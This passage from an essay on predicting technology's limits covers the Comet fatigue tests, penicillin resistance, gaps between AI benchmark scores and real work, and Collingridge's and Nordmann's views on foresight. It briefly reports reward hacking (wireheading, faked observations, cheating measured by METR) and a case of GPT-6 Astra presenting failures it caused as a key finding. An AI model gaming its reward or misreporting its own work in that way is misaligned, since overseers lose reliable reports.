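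*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* describes Bill Hibbard's proposal to score an agent on the state of the world according to its internal model, instead of on its raw observations, so that it would gain nothing by faking them. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent without one has worse problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

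People remember these four warnings partly because they resemble what happened later, and nobody has counted the predicted tensions that never appeared. The warnings also contain no rates. METR could not have used Ring and Orseau's formula to predict whether cheating would occur in 1% of runs or 30%, and Bainbridge could not have calculated how many growths a Polish doctor would miss.

### The Comet and the misleading test

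The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying paying passengers in May 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Pressurising the cabin stretched it slightly on every flight, and it relaxed during descent. Repeated stretching can crack metal under loads far too small to break it at once. Engineers had studied this effect, metal fatigue, in railway axles since the 1850s.

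De Havilland had also tested for fatigue. Its engineers put a section of cabin through more than 15,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, but the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators later worked out that the test was misleading because the engineers had earlier used the same section to show that the cabin could withstand twice its normal pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was greatest, and left it compressed once the pressure came off, so later cracks grew more slowly. No airliner in service had been through such a large overload. When investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole Comet in a tank of water, its cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

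So a limit can stay hidden even when engineers know the relevant law and run a test for it. Rare failures are harder still to find, because a test covers far fewer cases than the public will. Suppose that a developer tries an AI system on 10,000 requests and then releases it to users who make 100 million requests a day:

| True failure rate | Chance that the tests reveal it | Failures a day after release |
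|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 |

The table also applies only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. If the tests don't match real use, as with the Comet's cabin section, running more of them will not help.

### Penicillin and its users

Penicillin worked very well on individual patients, and its main limit came from treating millions of them. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered it in 1928, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that bacteria exposed to too little penicillin to kill them could become resistant. This was easy to show in the laboratory. He told a story about a Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. Mr X then infects his wife with the resistant bacteria, and she dies because the drug no longer works.

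In 1940, before anyone had treated a patient with purified penicillin, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford reported that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys it. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Much of the rise occurred because penicillin killed the vulnerable strains and left room for those that already made the enzyme. So patients who took their full dose also contributed, which Mr X's story leaves out. Fleming also could not have known that bacteria of different species pass resistance genes to each other, which Japanese researchers discovered in the late 1950s.

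Fleming foresaw resistance because he understood how it arose and could watch it happen in a dish. The extent of the problem depended on what doctors, patients and farmers did. By 2019 resistant bacteria were directly causing an estimated 1.27 million deaths a year.

Turing was less successful at predicting how people would behave. In his 1947 lecture he expected computers to take over the work of their programmers, and warned that programmers might protect their jobs by surrounding the work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". AI now writes most of the code at some companies, but programmers have been among its keenest users.

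### From test scores to paid work

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Real work has proved harder for such models than tests. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the graders' criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of test scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

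A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still fail every task, because an employer needs all the important parts to be right. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of the mistakes from an October round of the same project. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, included far too much information. However, Fable 5.1 usually made basic charts correctly on the first try, so Epoch AI had removed that task and now partly automates the work.

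Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between tests and work. Test designers often choose tasks that are easy to mark and set the difficulty by what earlier AIs could do instead of by what people can do, and developers sometimes train for the test. The gap can also close quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard when the test began, and that Fable 5 reached 15.8% about eight months later.

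In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares forecasts of time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. One estimate puts the 80% horizon of the best model on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and nine minutes. When he uses estimates for the same models that the companies were using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, they are 111 and 114. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of tasks, because tests that a computer can mark leave out much of the messiness of real work.

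He responds to three objections. One is that the 26.7 hours was converted from the model's score on Epoch AI's index, which may not be the ideal measure, rather than found by timing the model on tasks. That matters, but even if the conversion made the horizon three times too long, a gap of more than 40 times would remain. Another is that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the larger ratios, but not the gap for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

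The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some research tasks are impossible, for instance because the idea behind them is wrong. Suppose that 19% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an AI would have to succeed on nearly 99% of the possible ones. With β = 1, the formula for time horizons would then understate the AI's 80% horizon by a factor of 20, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

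OpenAI's figures partly support this. In October, its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of a little under two and a half hours. With β = 1, the 80% horizon should then be a little over half an hour, not 12 minutes. Impossible tasks would produce that pattern, but so would any work in which success depends only weakly on task length. Naam's comparison is good evidence that test horizons overstate what AI can do dependably at work, but a ratio at 50% success would measure the size of the overstatement more fairly.

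### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on motor cars worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars would affect cities and air, millions of drivers depended on them. The British academic David Collingridge used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to illustrate a general dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

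Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly, which favours small units, short building times and several competing designs. Suppose one system costs £100 million and another £110 million, but replacing the first would cost £200 million and the second only £20 million. The more expensive system is the better choice if the chance of needing a replacement is above about 6% (10/180), so a planner can choose between them without knowing what the harm will be.

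The *International AI Safety Report* restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, serious harm may come first. The difficulty Collingridge described was that society becomes dependent on a technology, whereas here the main difficulty is speed. Even a government with full power over AI companies could learn about a danger too late to use that power.

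One remedy in the report is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when specified evidence appears, such as stricter security once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Another is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. Both save time, but both depend on tests that can miss the danger, as de Havilland's testing of the Comet did.

Developers can also release a model in stages, which comes closer to what Collingridge wanted. Fortune reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to give only a handful of partners access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if the partners find a problem, but nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. The stages have to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI planned to open the rest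 of Astra to all paying ChatGPT users within days of its first release to selected organisations.

### Nordmann's objection

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks people can put too much effort into foresight. In *If and Then* (2007) he criticised a style of argument common in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with "if", as in "if machines could one day read our thoughts", and continues with "then", describing consequences that seem to need attention now. By the end, readers treat the "if" as something that will happen. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that devoting it to implausible futures leaves less for technologies already in use.

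He is right about the reasoning. If a scenario needs five developments, each with an even chance given the ones before, it has about a 3% chance of happening, however vividly somebody describes its last stage. But a low probability is not always a reason to ignore a scenario. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that people should consider the stakes as well as the likelihood when deciding what to study, and that some problems are worth thinking about early.

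Ring and Orseau's delusion box probably looked like one of Nordmann's incredible futures in 2011. It took up two researchers' time and a few pages of conference proceedings, so it hardly distracted anyone. Nordmann's objection that speculation draws attention away from present problems has more force when speculation fills the agenda of an ethics committee or a regulator. Such a body could ask what it would decide differently this year if the imagined technology were impossible, and move on if the answer is nothing.
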